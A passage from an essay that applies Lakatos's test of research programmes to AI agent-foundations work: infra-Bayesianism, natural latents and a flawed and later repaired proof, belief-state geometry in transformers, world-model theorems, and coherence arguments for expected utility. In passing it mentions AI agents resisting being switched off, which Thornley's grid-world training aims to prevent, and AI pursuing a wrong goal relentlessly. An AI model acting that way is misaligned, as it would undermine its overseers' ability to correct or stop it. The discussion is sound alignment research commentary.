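| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 |

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did about as badly as an agent that almost always pulled the worse machine. In the mostly risky ones, it beat only a Bayesian whose expectations were badly wrong, and matched the one whose expectations were right. Anyone who knew the definition could have predicted this pattern. In another test, one machine's chance of winning was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other's was between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the second machine, but Aryal and colleagues admit that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over those ranges would have chosen it too.

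Someone still has to choose the sets, much as someone has to choose α in Hintikka's systems. A set that is too small may leave out the actual world. If a set contains every possible world, all actions have the same worst case, so the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

### A limit on what agents can want

In 2021 Kosoy extended the theory to agents that are part of the physical world. In this version, called infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis covers both the laws of physics and which computations the universe is running, and the agent's goals are about those computations. It is a serious attempt to determine which worlds contain a given agent, a question Soares and Fallenstein couldn't answer.

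The mathematics requires goals to be monotonic, which means running one more computation can never make the world worse. If a mind is a computation, an agent with such goals can be indifferent to a mind in agony, but it can't prefer that the mind did not exist. Most people have that preference, so the preference counts as one of Lakatos's heuristic falsifiers. Restricting the theory to agents with monotonic goals would preserve the theorems but exclude most of the people an AI is supposed to serve. Marcus Ogren has since proposed a non-monotonic version, so the restriction may belong to the protective belt.

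### When two minds must share a concept

Two people can make exactly the same predictions using quite different concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine emphasized this, and it is a practical worry for anyone who wants to give an AI goals stated in human concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concept is also present, in some form, in another agent's model. They treat a concept as a latent variable, which an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe.

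Take a coin with an unknown bias and two separate batches of 1,000 flips. The bias is approximately a natural latent, because it approximately meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the bias, the first batch tells us nothing more about the second. The bias accounts for everything the batches have in common.
- **Redundancy.** We can recover the bias from either batch alone. For a fair coin, the estimate from 1,000 flips has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016, so the two estimates will usually be close.

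Temperature works the same way for a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it from any fair-sized region, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one region from those in a distant one.

The main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. The exact case has a short proof. Let M be a variable that makes the two batches independent, and let R be one that we can calculate from either batch:

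1. Fix the value of M. The batches are now independent.
2. So the value of R calculated from the first batch is independent of the value calculated from the second.
3. But these are always the same value, and a quantity can only be independent of itself if it doesn't vary.
4. So once M is fixed, R is fixed too.

Suppose Alice's concept is a natural latent, and Bob makes the same predictions about the two batches. Any concept of Bob's that fully explains what the batches have in common then determines Alice's. If his is also a natural latent, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either batch itself as his explanation, because once he knows a whole batch, the other adds no information about it. For Bob's concept to determine Alice's in both cases, she must be able to recover hers from either batch alone.

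Exact natural latents are very rare, so the theory is only useful if it tolerates small errors. Suppose two sensors measure the same random bit and disagree 1% of the time. Their readings share about 0.92 bits of information, but any variable that can be calculated with certainty from each reading alone must be constant. The largest variable that satisfies redundancy therefore carries no information about the readings, while the smallest that satisfies mediation carries about 0.99 bits. Peter Gács and János Körner defined the redundancy maximum in 1973, and Aaron Wyner defined the mediation minimum in 1975.

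Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does tolerate them. In their worked example, the recoverable variable is whether a batch of coin flips has more heads or more tails. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the other's majority, because the two majorities rarely differ unless the coin is nearly fair. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

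### A counterexample and a failed proof

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the two parts. In practice their predictions would differ slightly, and Wentworth and Lorell found that this can ruin the result. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two strings of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the strings are identical, and Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a quadrillion.

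About 50 bits of evidence would turn either view into the other, but Alice's and Bob's natural latents differ by a million bits. Alice's latent is the whole string, while Bob's is empty. Both meet the two conditions with errors of about a billionth of a bit.

Wentworth and Lorell considered three repairs: a different measure of how close two sets of predictions are, an extra requirement on latents, and a theory built around one true distribution. They soon proved a limit on the damage for one kind of latent, but called the limit mediocre because it gets worse as the number of parts increases. A reader questioned whether anything needed repair, since one decisive experiment can give scientists a new set of concepts. That is a fair point about science, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether an AI means the same thing as they do.

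A longer episode began with the redundancy condition, which has a strict version and a loose one. The strict version requires each part to almost determine the latent. The loose version only requires each part to give as much information about the latent as both parts do together, so the latent may include random noise that nobody could recover. Even the coin's bias meets the loose condition only roughly, because a second batch reduces the standard error from 0.016 to 0.011. That reduction adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are.

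Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a loose natural latent exists, a strict one exists whose errors are at most some fixed multiple of the loose one's. In April 2025 they offered a $500 prize for a proof. That August they closed the competition with a proof of their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which they expected to be foundational for nearly all their later work. One reader congratulated them and admitted having worried that they were only shoring up the agenda's foundations.

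Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen studied the proof for about 20 hours, hoping to improve it, and found a fatal flaw. One step was supposed to increase the errors by at most a small multiple, but they found cases where the increase had no limit. The main theorem about mediation and redundancy doesn't depend on that step. But Wentworth and Lorell had relied on the result when they based the final version of *Natural Latents* on the strict condition and said this lost no generality, and they added a correction.

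Two weeks later Lorell fixed the faulty step by measuring errors differently. The agenda had always used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse predictions are when they use the wrong distribution. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), Lorell proved that the errors grow at most fivefold under a related measure. He conceded that the new measure looked "somewhat ad-hoc by comparison" and wanted a better justification for it. A commenter suggested that the original step failed because the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives little weight to errors in cases that are very unlikely under one distribution, even if they are common under the other.

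In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen went back to the original measure and searched for counterexamples by computer. The best strict latent never had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best loose one. They couldn't prove that this bound always holds, but thought an automated theorem prover might do so "in the next year or two".

Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell, working with several AI models, published a proof of the original conjecture, which the proof checker Lean had verified. It guarantees a strict latent with an error at most 1,771 times that of the best loose one. If the best loose latent has an error of 0.001 bits, the bound for the strict one is 1.771 bits, which is too weak to be useful in most cases. Other people soon reduced the multiple to 96 with the help of AI, and one of them extended the theorem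 to any number of parts. The multiple can't be less than about 1.95.

### Do learners converge?

Wentworth's larger claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is organised. As evidence, Wentworth and Lorell argue that babies must already have most concepts before they learn the words for them, since they need only a handful of examples of each word. They also note that neural networks seem to contain concepts that people can recognise, and that engineers can often merge networks that were trained separately. But these facts give the theory little support, since it was meant to explain them.

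Wentworth and Lorell also cite Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures to check whether vision models and language models treated the same items as similar. Language models that were better at language agreed more with the vision models, even though they had learned only from text. The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues did not know whether to call that strong or weak agreement. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the internal representations of different text models without any matched examples, which would hardly be possible if the representations had no structure in common.

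Critics reply that all these models learn from photographs and text that people made, so the agreement may come from human culture as much as from the world. I think this is the most serious gap in the evidence.

A better test would compare learners that get their data about the same world from different sources, such as a model trained on text and one trained only on raw instrument measurements.

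Another objection is historical. Temperature is a standard example of a natural latent, but nobody before 1600 had a precise concept of it, although people had always felt heat and cold. This doesn't refute the theorem, which applies only to agents whose concepts fully explain what the parts of a system have in common, and nobody in 1600 could explain that for a gas. But this restriction makes the hypothesis much weaker. It now implies only that minds will share a concept once they understand the same system equally well, and an advanced AI may understand many systems much better than we do.

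Machine-learning researchers had also noticed convergence before Wentworth proposed the hypothesis, so convergence in general isn't a novel prediction. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that a simple linear map could translate between word representations learned separately from different languages. Two years later Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues trained several networks from different random starting points and found that they reliably learned some of the same features but not others.

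A specific prediction about which concepts learners will share could still be novel, though there is earlier work here too. *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023) generalised Gács and Körner's quantity and trained a network to separate what two sources of data share from what is unique to each. It did not offer Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee about translation between agents, so the newer theory has something of its own to test. One could choose two parts of a dataset, calculate which variables meet both conditions, and predict before training that every network that models the data well will represent those variables, while networks may differ on the rest. Nobody seems to have published such a test for natural latents. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner complained in 2023 that the agenda's theorems fell well short of the hypothesis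 and that it had few experiments, and the second complaint still seems fair.

### Which repairs added something

None of these researchers has published a Lakatosian assessment of their own agenda. The classification below applies Lakatos's definitions to the changes they made.

| Change | Trouble it removed | What else came out |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of probabilities | No hypothesis is true | Better bounds for robust learning |
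| Extra number in the update | Agents abandon their plans | A general rule that includes Bayes's as a special case |
| Nirvana | Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Similar answers to some related puzzles |
| Different measure of error | The failed proof of 2025 | Little so far |
| Computer-checked proof | The failed proof of 2025 | An extension to any number of parts |

The hard core of infra-Bayesianism is that an agent should rely on what it can guarantee when it can't describe its world. As mathematics, it looks modestly progressive, mainly because of its regret bounds. The move to sets of probability distributions also follows from the programme's own heuristic, since Kosoy had published a method of forecasting with such sets in 2017, three years before the theory had a name. Its closest rivals are robust reinforcement learning and the economics of ambiguity, and much of what looks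 distinctive about it is already in one or the other. The Nirvana trick comes closest to an ad hoc adjustment. The theory has not yet succeeded as a model of real agents, because the experiments so far mostly confirm that programs designed to be cautious behave cautiously.

For natural latents, the hard core is that shared concepts come from the structure of the world rather than the peculiarities of a mind. The theorem about mediation and redundancy is short, correct and easy to apply, and it bears on Quine's problem, which comes from outside the programme. Natural latents have a close rival in Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which allows many latent variables at once, each attached to the observations it helps to explain. If points fall into four clusters, for example, one variable could give the centre of each cluster and another could describe a shape they all share. Researchers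 have since derived the exact agreement theorem for natural latents as a special case of Eisenstat's. This overlap suggests a crisp abstraction, as with Wentworth's inequality about cells.

The change of error measure shows why it is risky to judge a repair early. In October 2025 it looked ad hoc even to Lorell, and a critic could have called the episode degenerating. Ten months later he had the result under the original measure and no longer needed the repair. But Lakatos's warning about programmes that solve only their own problems applies to what happened next, when people competed to lower the multiple and someone opened a prediction market on how low it would go. One person working on the problem said it wasn't particularly important for the wider agenda. A multiple close to 2 might come with a proof that explains why the theorem is true. The first proof doesn't explain this, and Lorell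 declined to write it out in prose.

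## Formal results that make predictions about trained networks

Researchers in agent foundations want theories that cover every agent, and language models now plan and act well enough to be good test cases. Anyone can download an open model and inspect every number inside it. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, a commenter who had given a university talk on the field asked why almost nobody had applied its mathematics to these models, for example to find out whether ChatGPT does anything like logical induction, whether Gemini is an infra-Bayesian reasoner, or whether Claude finds natural abstractions. In most of the papers the commenter knew of, researchers just asked models questions, such as what they would do in Newcomb's problem, which doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency.

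Some formal alignment theories rule out too little to be tested on trained networks yet. For example, no record of ChatGPT's forecasts could show that it isn't a logical inductor. To test whether Gemini is infra-Bayesian, someone would first have to specify which sets of probabilities it uses. Three lines of work lead to claims that people can check on trained systems. Nobody seems to have judged them by Lakatos's test, so the verdicts below are this report's application of his definitions.

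### Beliefs about hidden states

Physicists developed computational mechanics to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Its hard core is the claim that a perfect predictor can store two histories as the same memory state only if they imply the same probabilities for everything that follows, even if its only task is to predict the next symbol.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and starts again, as in 010 011 010. The machine has three hidden states, one for each step. An observer who arrives at a random moment can work out the probability of each state from the digits:

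| Digits seen | About to print 0 | About to print 1 | About to print a random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The observer gives the next digit the same odds at the start as after seeing 1, 0, but the odds for later digits differ. After 1, 0, another 0 would make the following digit certain to be 1, whereas a 0 at the start would make a following 1 only two-thirds likely. So a network that learns to predict this machine should distinguish between the two situations, even though it is trained only to predict the next digit.

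The three probabilities in a row form a belief state. They add up to 1, so we can draw them as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. This machine produces only a handful of points. Another process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters. Each state favours one letter and tends to persist, but it can produce any of the letters, so the observer never becomes certain. Each letter moves every point in the triangle by a fixed rule, and repeating these moves creates copies of the pattern within itself, so the possible belief states form a fractal.

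Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on Mess3 sequences. For each position in a sequence, the transformer computes a list of 64 numbers, its activations. They knew the correct belief state for every sequence, so they found the linear map that best turned activations into belief states. When they plotted the map's outputs, they saw the fractal.

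With 64 numbers to combine, it's easy to find a pattern that means nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that standard methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. But Shai and colleagues had good controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle.

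Mess3 can't distinguish a network that stores belief states from one that stores only the odds of the next letter, because the two correspond one to one. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the next bit the same odds. Distances between belief states accounted for most of the variation in distances inside the network (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), while differences in next-bit odds accounted for much less (0.31). The pattern appeared only when they combined the activations of all the network's layers, which the theory allows but didn't predict.

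Computational mechanics does not imply that a linear map should recover the belief states from a network. A hand-built network solves the same task perfectly without storing them in linear form. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) instead attributes the success of linear maps to constraints in the networks' architecture. If that is right, computational mechanics deserves credit for predicting what the network stores, but not for how easily we can read it.

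### Repairs and larger models

The first anomaly appeared between the two steps of a transformer layer. The layer first gathers information from earlier letters, a step called attention, and then transforms the result. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found the expected fractal after the second step but a different one after the first. Bayes's rule processes letters one at a time, whereas attention takes in all the earlier letters at once and adds up a contribution from each. They rewrote the update to fit that restriction, so that it starts from the average belief state and adds, for each earlier letter, the correction that letter alone would justify.

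The new equation produced the unexpected fractal, but this earns it little credit because the researchers wrote it for that purpose. It also implied how quickly attention should fade with distance. In one network, the attention weight should shrink to 55% of its value with each step back, so about 5% should remain after five more steps. The trained network came close to this. The repair therefore added new content that observation confirmed, and it followed from the programme's own method of deriving activations from optimal prediction.

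*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) made a larger correction. Shai and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that a network with the lowest possible error needs about as many dimensions as the simplest model of its data has states. The 2026 paper tested this by merging the outputs of five independent processes, each with three dimensions, into one stream with an alphabet of 432 symbols. The combined process has 3⁵ = 243 dimensions, so its belief states vary in 242. A network that tracks each process separately needs only two dimensions for each, or 10 in total.

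Both predictions were derived before the networks were examined, and the networks used about 10 dimensions. The 2024 suggestion was therefore wrong for data that splits into independent processes. Revising it was progressive, because the revision also implied that the network would keep each process in a separate set of directions. Even when the processes interacted, so that tracking them separately made predictions worse, the networks first learned to track them separately and only slowly added dimensions.

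*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports a stranger success with sequences that have no finite description in terms of ordinary hidden states but can be described with a few numbers using the mathematics of quantum states. Transformers and an older type of network both learned the compact description.

All these networks were small, and researchers had trained them on artificial data. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden processes, most of which they had invented for the study. They could read belief states from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief state inside a model moved its predictions towards those that the new state implied, but inserting a random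 belief state did not have this effect.

The high R² values are weaker evidence than they seem, because for most of the processes the fit stayed surprisingly good even when the letters in the prompt were independent of one another and there was no hidden process to track. Real sequences usually gave a higher R² than independent letters, and the size of this gap correlated with the theoretical gap (correlations of 0.59 to 0.86, depending on the model), which is better evidence. The results also cover only processes that the models could predict well, because Balcells and colleagues selected for this.

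Ordinary text is much harder to test on because its hidden states are unknown. Jerpelea (2026) therefore added one in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. While a language model wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea nudged it towards one of eight unrelated features at a time, and the active feature occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring. A new network trained on this text tracked the active feature with an R² of 0.49. But a control network, whose training text jumped between the same eight features in no particular order, reached 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the fit came from recognising the features, and only 0.08 came from learning how they follow one another.

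Jerpelea's other result is cleaner. The true order of eight states on a ring fitted the network's average activations best out of the 2,520 possible arrangements, and it did not stand out in the controls.

Levinson's *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for belief states in a language model without planting any there first. In five of 13 candidate groups of features in Gemma-2-9B, a mixture of the features predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also had some support from a steering experiment, and its score of 0.42 was not far above the 0.36 of a randomly assembled group. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

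### Who gets the credit for the fractal

The fractal is the best example so far of the kind of advance prediction Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for. Researchers used the theory to calculate a peculiar shape, then looked for it in a trained network and found it. Without the theory, probably no one would have had a reason to look for that shape.

Computational mechanics shares its belief states with the theory of decisions under partial observation, as Piotrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Karl Åström and others had developed that theory by the 1960s. In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues at DeepMind found that networks trained on families of prediction and gambling tasks closely resemble ideal Bayesian agents in both their behaviour and their internal computation. A rival programme could therefore have predicted the fractal by plotting its own belief states, but none seems to have done so. The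 results on attention, separate tracking and quantum descriptions are more distinctive of computational mechanics.

The fractal supports a hard core about prediction. That hard core includes no goals, choices or utilities, so the fractal doesn't support expected utility theory or logical induction. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of Shai's co-authors in 2024, also helped announce the agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon, but sharing a researcher doesn't give two programmes the same hard core. The natural abstraction hypothesis is closer, because it is also a claim that networks learn the structure of what they are trained on. But the experimenters chose the structure of the data, and they didn't test which concepts two different learners would share.

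Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) do use the word "agent" in *Beliefs in feedback*, for each of two simple machines that respond to each other. They trained transformers on the machines' joint output. The networks kept beliefs about each machine in a separate place (R² of at least 0.992), and the researchers could alter one set without altering the other. They also prove that two such agents in a loop can produce any joint process, so calling something an agent in this sense rules out nothing. The machines have no goals, and the success again supports the theory of prediction rather than a theory of agents.

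Computational mechanics may still matter for alignment. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that safety requires an account of how training data shapes a network's internal structure, because two networks can do equally well in training and behave differently elsewhere. Computational mechanics provides such an account, and a precise one, for simple data.

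### What a competent agent must know

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because a robot can respond directly to the world around it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this can't work for an agent with a wide enough range of long-term abilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for very different things. Richens and colleagues mean the probabilities of what will happen next, for every situation and every action. They assume that:

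- the environment has finitely many states, the agent always sees the current one, and it can get from any state to any other
- the agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results never change
- the agent doesn't choose at random
- for every goal with at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance

Someone who can set the agent's goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability p of any result of any action, with an error of at most

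√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that a push opens a stiff door 80% of the time. If the agent can handle goals with 101 steps and δ is 0.1, the error is at most √(0.32/90), or about 0.06. If δ is 0.5, the bound rises only to 0.08, so even a mediocre agent must know a lot about the door if it can pursue long goals. But for a result with a probability of 0.1%, the bound with δ = 0.1 is about 0.5%, nearly five times the probability itself, so a competent agent might know almost nothing about unlikely accidents.

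The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two tasks, each of which requires pushing the door 100 times. The agent succeeds at one task if the door opens at most r times, and at the other if it opens more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A perfect agent picks the task it is more likely to succeed at, so as we raise r from 0 to 100, it switches tasks at 80. We can estimate the probability that the door opens from this switching point, without looking inside the agent.

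Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure on agents trained in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could pursue longer goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the bound suggests. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them, but the extraction still worked. This is encouraging because no real agent will be competent at every goal. A similar test on language models seems possible, since they accept goals as instructions, but the world they work in is far more complex than one with 20 states.

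The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues also prove that such an agent's behaviour needn't reveal anything about the probabilities. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that the agent's behaviour contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), from the agent foundations group Dovetail, has since removed two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and it may be unable to see its state. Cifuentes also found that a smaller set of goals is enough, with an error of order log n / n.

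The theorem depends on the goals referring to the true states of the world. Because they do, it holds even for an agent to which all states look the same. Such an agent can do no better than choose the right task at the start and then move at random. Only the initial choice takes intelligence, because it requires predicting how often something will happen. The agent may even achieve a goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world.

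This weakens the claim that the world model emerged without anyone putting it in. An agent that always bets correctly on how often a door will open obviously has information about how often it opens. The theorem's contribution is to show how little competence is enough and how the error shrinks, neither of which is obvious. The theorem succeeds as mathematics, and it contradicts what Brooks argued.

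The result by Richens and colleagues came late as a prediction about trained networks. Kenneth Li and colleagues had already found in 2022 that a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello kept track of the board. The general idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that this theorem shows only that the regulator's responses are not random, and that even a regulator that always does the same thing would count as a model. They are right that their own result is much stronger.

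The hard core here is that competence requires knowledge. Richens and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that the agent's preferences are rational, and contrast their world-model theorem with Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem. Savage showed that an agent that obeys certain axioms behaves as if it had a utility function and probabilities, but those probabilities can be completely wrong about the world. The world-model theorem does not support expected utility theory, because an agent can meet the theorem's conditions without having consistent preferences of its own.

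### Why capable agents might have consistent preferences

Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay a cent for each swap it prefers. If it starts with A, someone can trade it B, then C, then A again, leaving it three cents poorer. They can repeat this until it runs out of money. Coherence arguments generalise from such cases to the claim that evolution, training or the agent itself should tend to remove exploitable preferences, so a sufficiently capable agent should act as if it were maximising expected utility.

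The cycle is a good argument against cyclic preferences. But expected utility theory also requires complete preferences, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone might be unable to choose between a job as a teacher and one as a baker. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 for the teaching job would make her choose it. But she may well still be unable to choose, even though she would certainly prefer the teaching job with the £100 to the same job without it. Her preferences are then incomplete, and no single utility function can represent them.

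Someone could try to exploit the gap by getting her to swap the better-paid teaching job for the bakery job, and then the bakery job for the worse-paid teaching job. She doesn't mind either swap, but together they leave her £100 worse off. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that she can protect herself with a simple rule of never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She can still take the bakery job, but she must then refuse the worse-paid teaching job, so she avoids the loss and still has no utility function.

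In a 2023 post, *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell compared a person with gaps in their preferences to a committee in which every member has a veto. The members could often all do better on average by agreeing in advance to give way to each other in certain cases, and a committee that made enough of these deals would end up acting on a single utility function. This is a good reason to expect some gaps to close, but whether all of them do depends on whether anything in the agent's design or training leads it to make the deals.

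Designers may also want agents to keep incomplete preferences. In 2024 Elliott Thornley and colleagues trained small agents in simple grid worlds to pursue their goals well while choosing at random between shorter and longer runs, in the hope that similar agents would not resist being switched off. Results from grid worlds provide little evidence about advanced AI, but the experiment shows that training can aim for incomplete preferences as well as complete ones.

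### Two measurements of coherence

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They repeatedly asked each model to choose between two outcomes, then fitted a randomly varying utility to each outcome. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the fit predicts that the model will choose the first about 76% of the time. More capable models fitted this description better. Their preferences had fewer cycles, and the values they gave to gambles were closer to the average value of the prizes.

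The result from Mazeika and colleagues partly supports Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction that capable AIs would put weights on outcomes. But the models had to pick one of two options. A teacher who can't decide between two options but has to pick one might also give answers that fit a utility function reasonably well. Finding gaps in preferences would require improving one option slightly and checking whether a near-even choice shifts towards it. Mazeika and colleagues tested for cycles but not for gaps, so their result doesn't answer the objection about incomplete preferences.

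Imitation of human writing also predicts much of what they found, because most people's stated preferences are fairly consistent and larger models are better at imitating what people write. Choices like Allais's, where people reliably depart from expected utility theory, could help separate the two explanations. If larger models copy the human pattern in these choices, they are imitating, but imitation can't easily explain it if they follow the theory instead. The result about gambles is a step toward this test, but it doesn't decide between the explanations.

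Alexander Hägele and colleagues seem to report the opposite trend in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models the same tasks many times and split the errors into bias, which is the error that remains in the average answer, and variance, which is the scatter around that average. They define incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. The effect of size was mixed, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

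Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. Suppose a small model's error consists of 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, which makes its incoherence 25%. A larger model has 0.02 from bias and 0.04 from variance. Both kinds of error are lower, and the total has fallen from 0.40 to 0.06, but incoherence has risen to 67%.

The two papers measure different things, so both can be right. Mazeika and colleagues compare choices between outcomes after averaging over repeated answers, which removes most of the variation that Hägele and colleagues study. A chess player can always prefer winning to drawing and drawing to losing, and still blunder at random. Hägele and colleagues also measure bias relative to the task's correct answer, so a model that steadily pursued some other goal would score as coherent, whether or not it had sensible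 preferences about anything else.

Hägele and colleagues' result bears on how advanced AI might fail. If capable models' remaining mistakes on long tasks are mostly random, their failures will look more like accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That counts somewhat against the picture of advanced AI as a relentless optimiser, but not against expected utility theory as an account of what the models prefer.

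Of the three lines of work, coherence has the weakest case for a new success. The prediction came before the evidence, but imitation explains much of that evidence, and the most disputed axiom was not tested. Any credit goes to expected utility theory, and a success could count against the neighbouring infra-Bayesian agenda. An infra-Bayesian agent that doesn't know the odds can choose between bets in ways that no single probability explains. If a model's choices fitted one utility function and one set of probabilities even when it hadn't been told the odds, that would be good evidence for expected utility theory and evidence against the claim that the model uses infra-Bayesian reasoning.

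## How long a programme may go without success

Most of the formal agendas have produced sound mathematics, but few have made predictions about real systems that rival agendas could not also have made. Funders still have to decide whether to keep paying for them. Lakatos allowed a programme to fail for a while without saying how long, so his test seems least helpful when a funder or a young researcher would most want to use it.

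### Feyerabend's dilemma

Paul Feyerabend pressed this objection in *Against Method* (1975). If people treat the test as a rule, scientists leave degenerating programmes and funders stop paying for them. Some of those programmes would have recovered, so the rule destroys good science, which is the fault Lakatos had found in Popper. If people treat the test only as a description, it has no force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this version to a police force that may call people criminals but can never arrest anyone. A scientist can admit that a programme is degenerating, answer any complaint with Feyerabend's question, "why not wait a bit longer?", and carry on as before.

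Lakatos officially chose the second option. He said that he appraised programmes and had no advice for scientists or grant-givers about what to do next. He asked only that people who stay with a degenerating programme admit that its predictions have failed, or that it has stopped making any.

Lakatos did not keep to this. In *The History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), he also wrote that journal editors should refuse such people's papers and foundations should refuse them money. Few researchers can work for long without either, so this is a fairly harsh form of the first option. Lakatos had drafts of Feyerabend's argument for the last six years of his life. In his surviving letters, he threatens to take Feyerabend to pieces but gives no counterargument. Alan Musgrave, who co-wrote the Encyclopedia's entry on Lakatos, tried to answer the argument in 1976, but he and his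 co-author still call the matter an open problem.

The dilemma is weaker in practice, because hardly anyone has to choose between closing a programme and ignoring its record. A funder with ten million dollars can divide the money among several programmes. If she thinks one is degenerating, she can pay for five researchers instead of thirty, which keeps it going in case it recovers. To set that share sensibly, she needs the honest record Lakatos asked for, and she won't have it if researchers describe every failure as what they had intended all along. But Feyerabend is right that Lakatos's definitions don't determine how large the share should be.

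### A verdict that lasted thirteen years

One appraisal went badly wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with the encouragement and active collaboration of his colleague Lakatos, applied the test to two research programmes on intelligence. One attributed differences in average IQ scores between groups mainly to heredity, and the other attributed them to the environment. Urbach concluded that the environmental programme was degenerating by comparison with its rival.

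In 1987 James Flynn published *Massive IQ Gains in Fourteen Nations*, which reported rises of 5 to 25 points within a single generation. The higher-scoring groups were the children and grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, and genes don't change that fast, so the cause had to be environmental. The Encyclopedia calls Urbach's paper "something of an 'own goal'" for Lakatos's method.

A defender can say that Urbach may have been right about the research that existed in 1974, and that Lakatos always allowed for comebacks. Flynn's result doesn't show what causes any other difference between groups, but it does show that the environment can produce gaps as large as the ones in dispute, which was a large part of what the environmental programme needed to show. A government that had cut off the programme in 1974 would have backed the wrong side for the thirteen years before Flynn's result.

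Some of the test scores that Flynn used were already in school and military records when Urbach wrote. So a programme can look degenerate partly because nobody has examined evidence that is already available. That may be true of parts of agent foundations, since few people have applied its mathematics to the language models that anyone can now download. Still, we can't infer from one reversal how often such verdicts are wrong. To find out, someone would have to count the programmes that looked degenerate and stayed that way, and historians have less reason to write about those.

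### Neither progress nor decline

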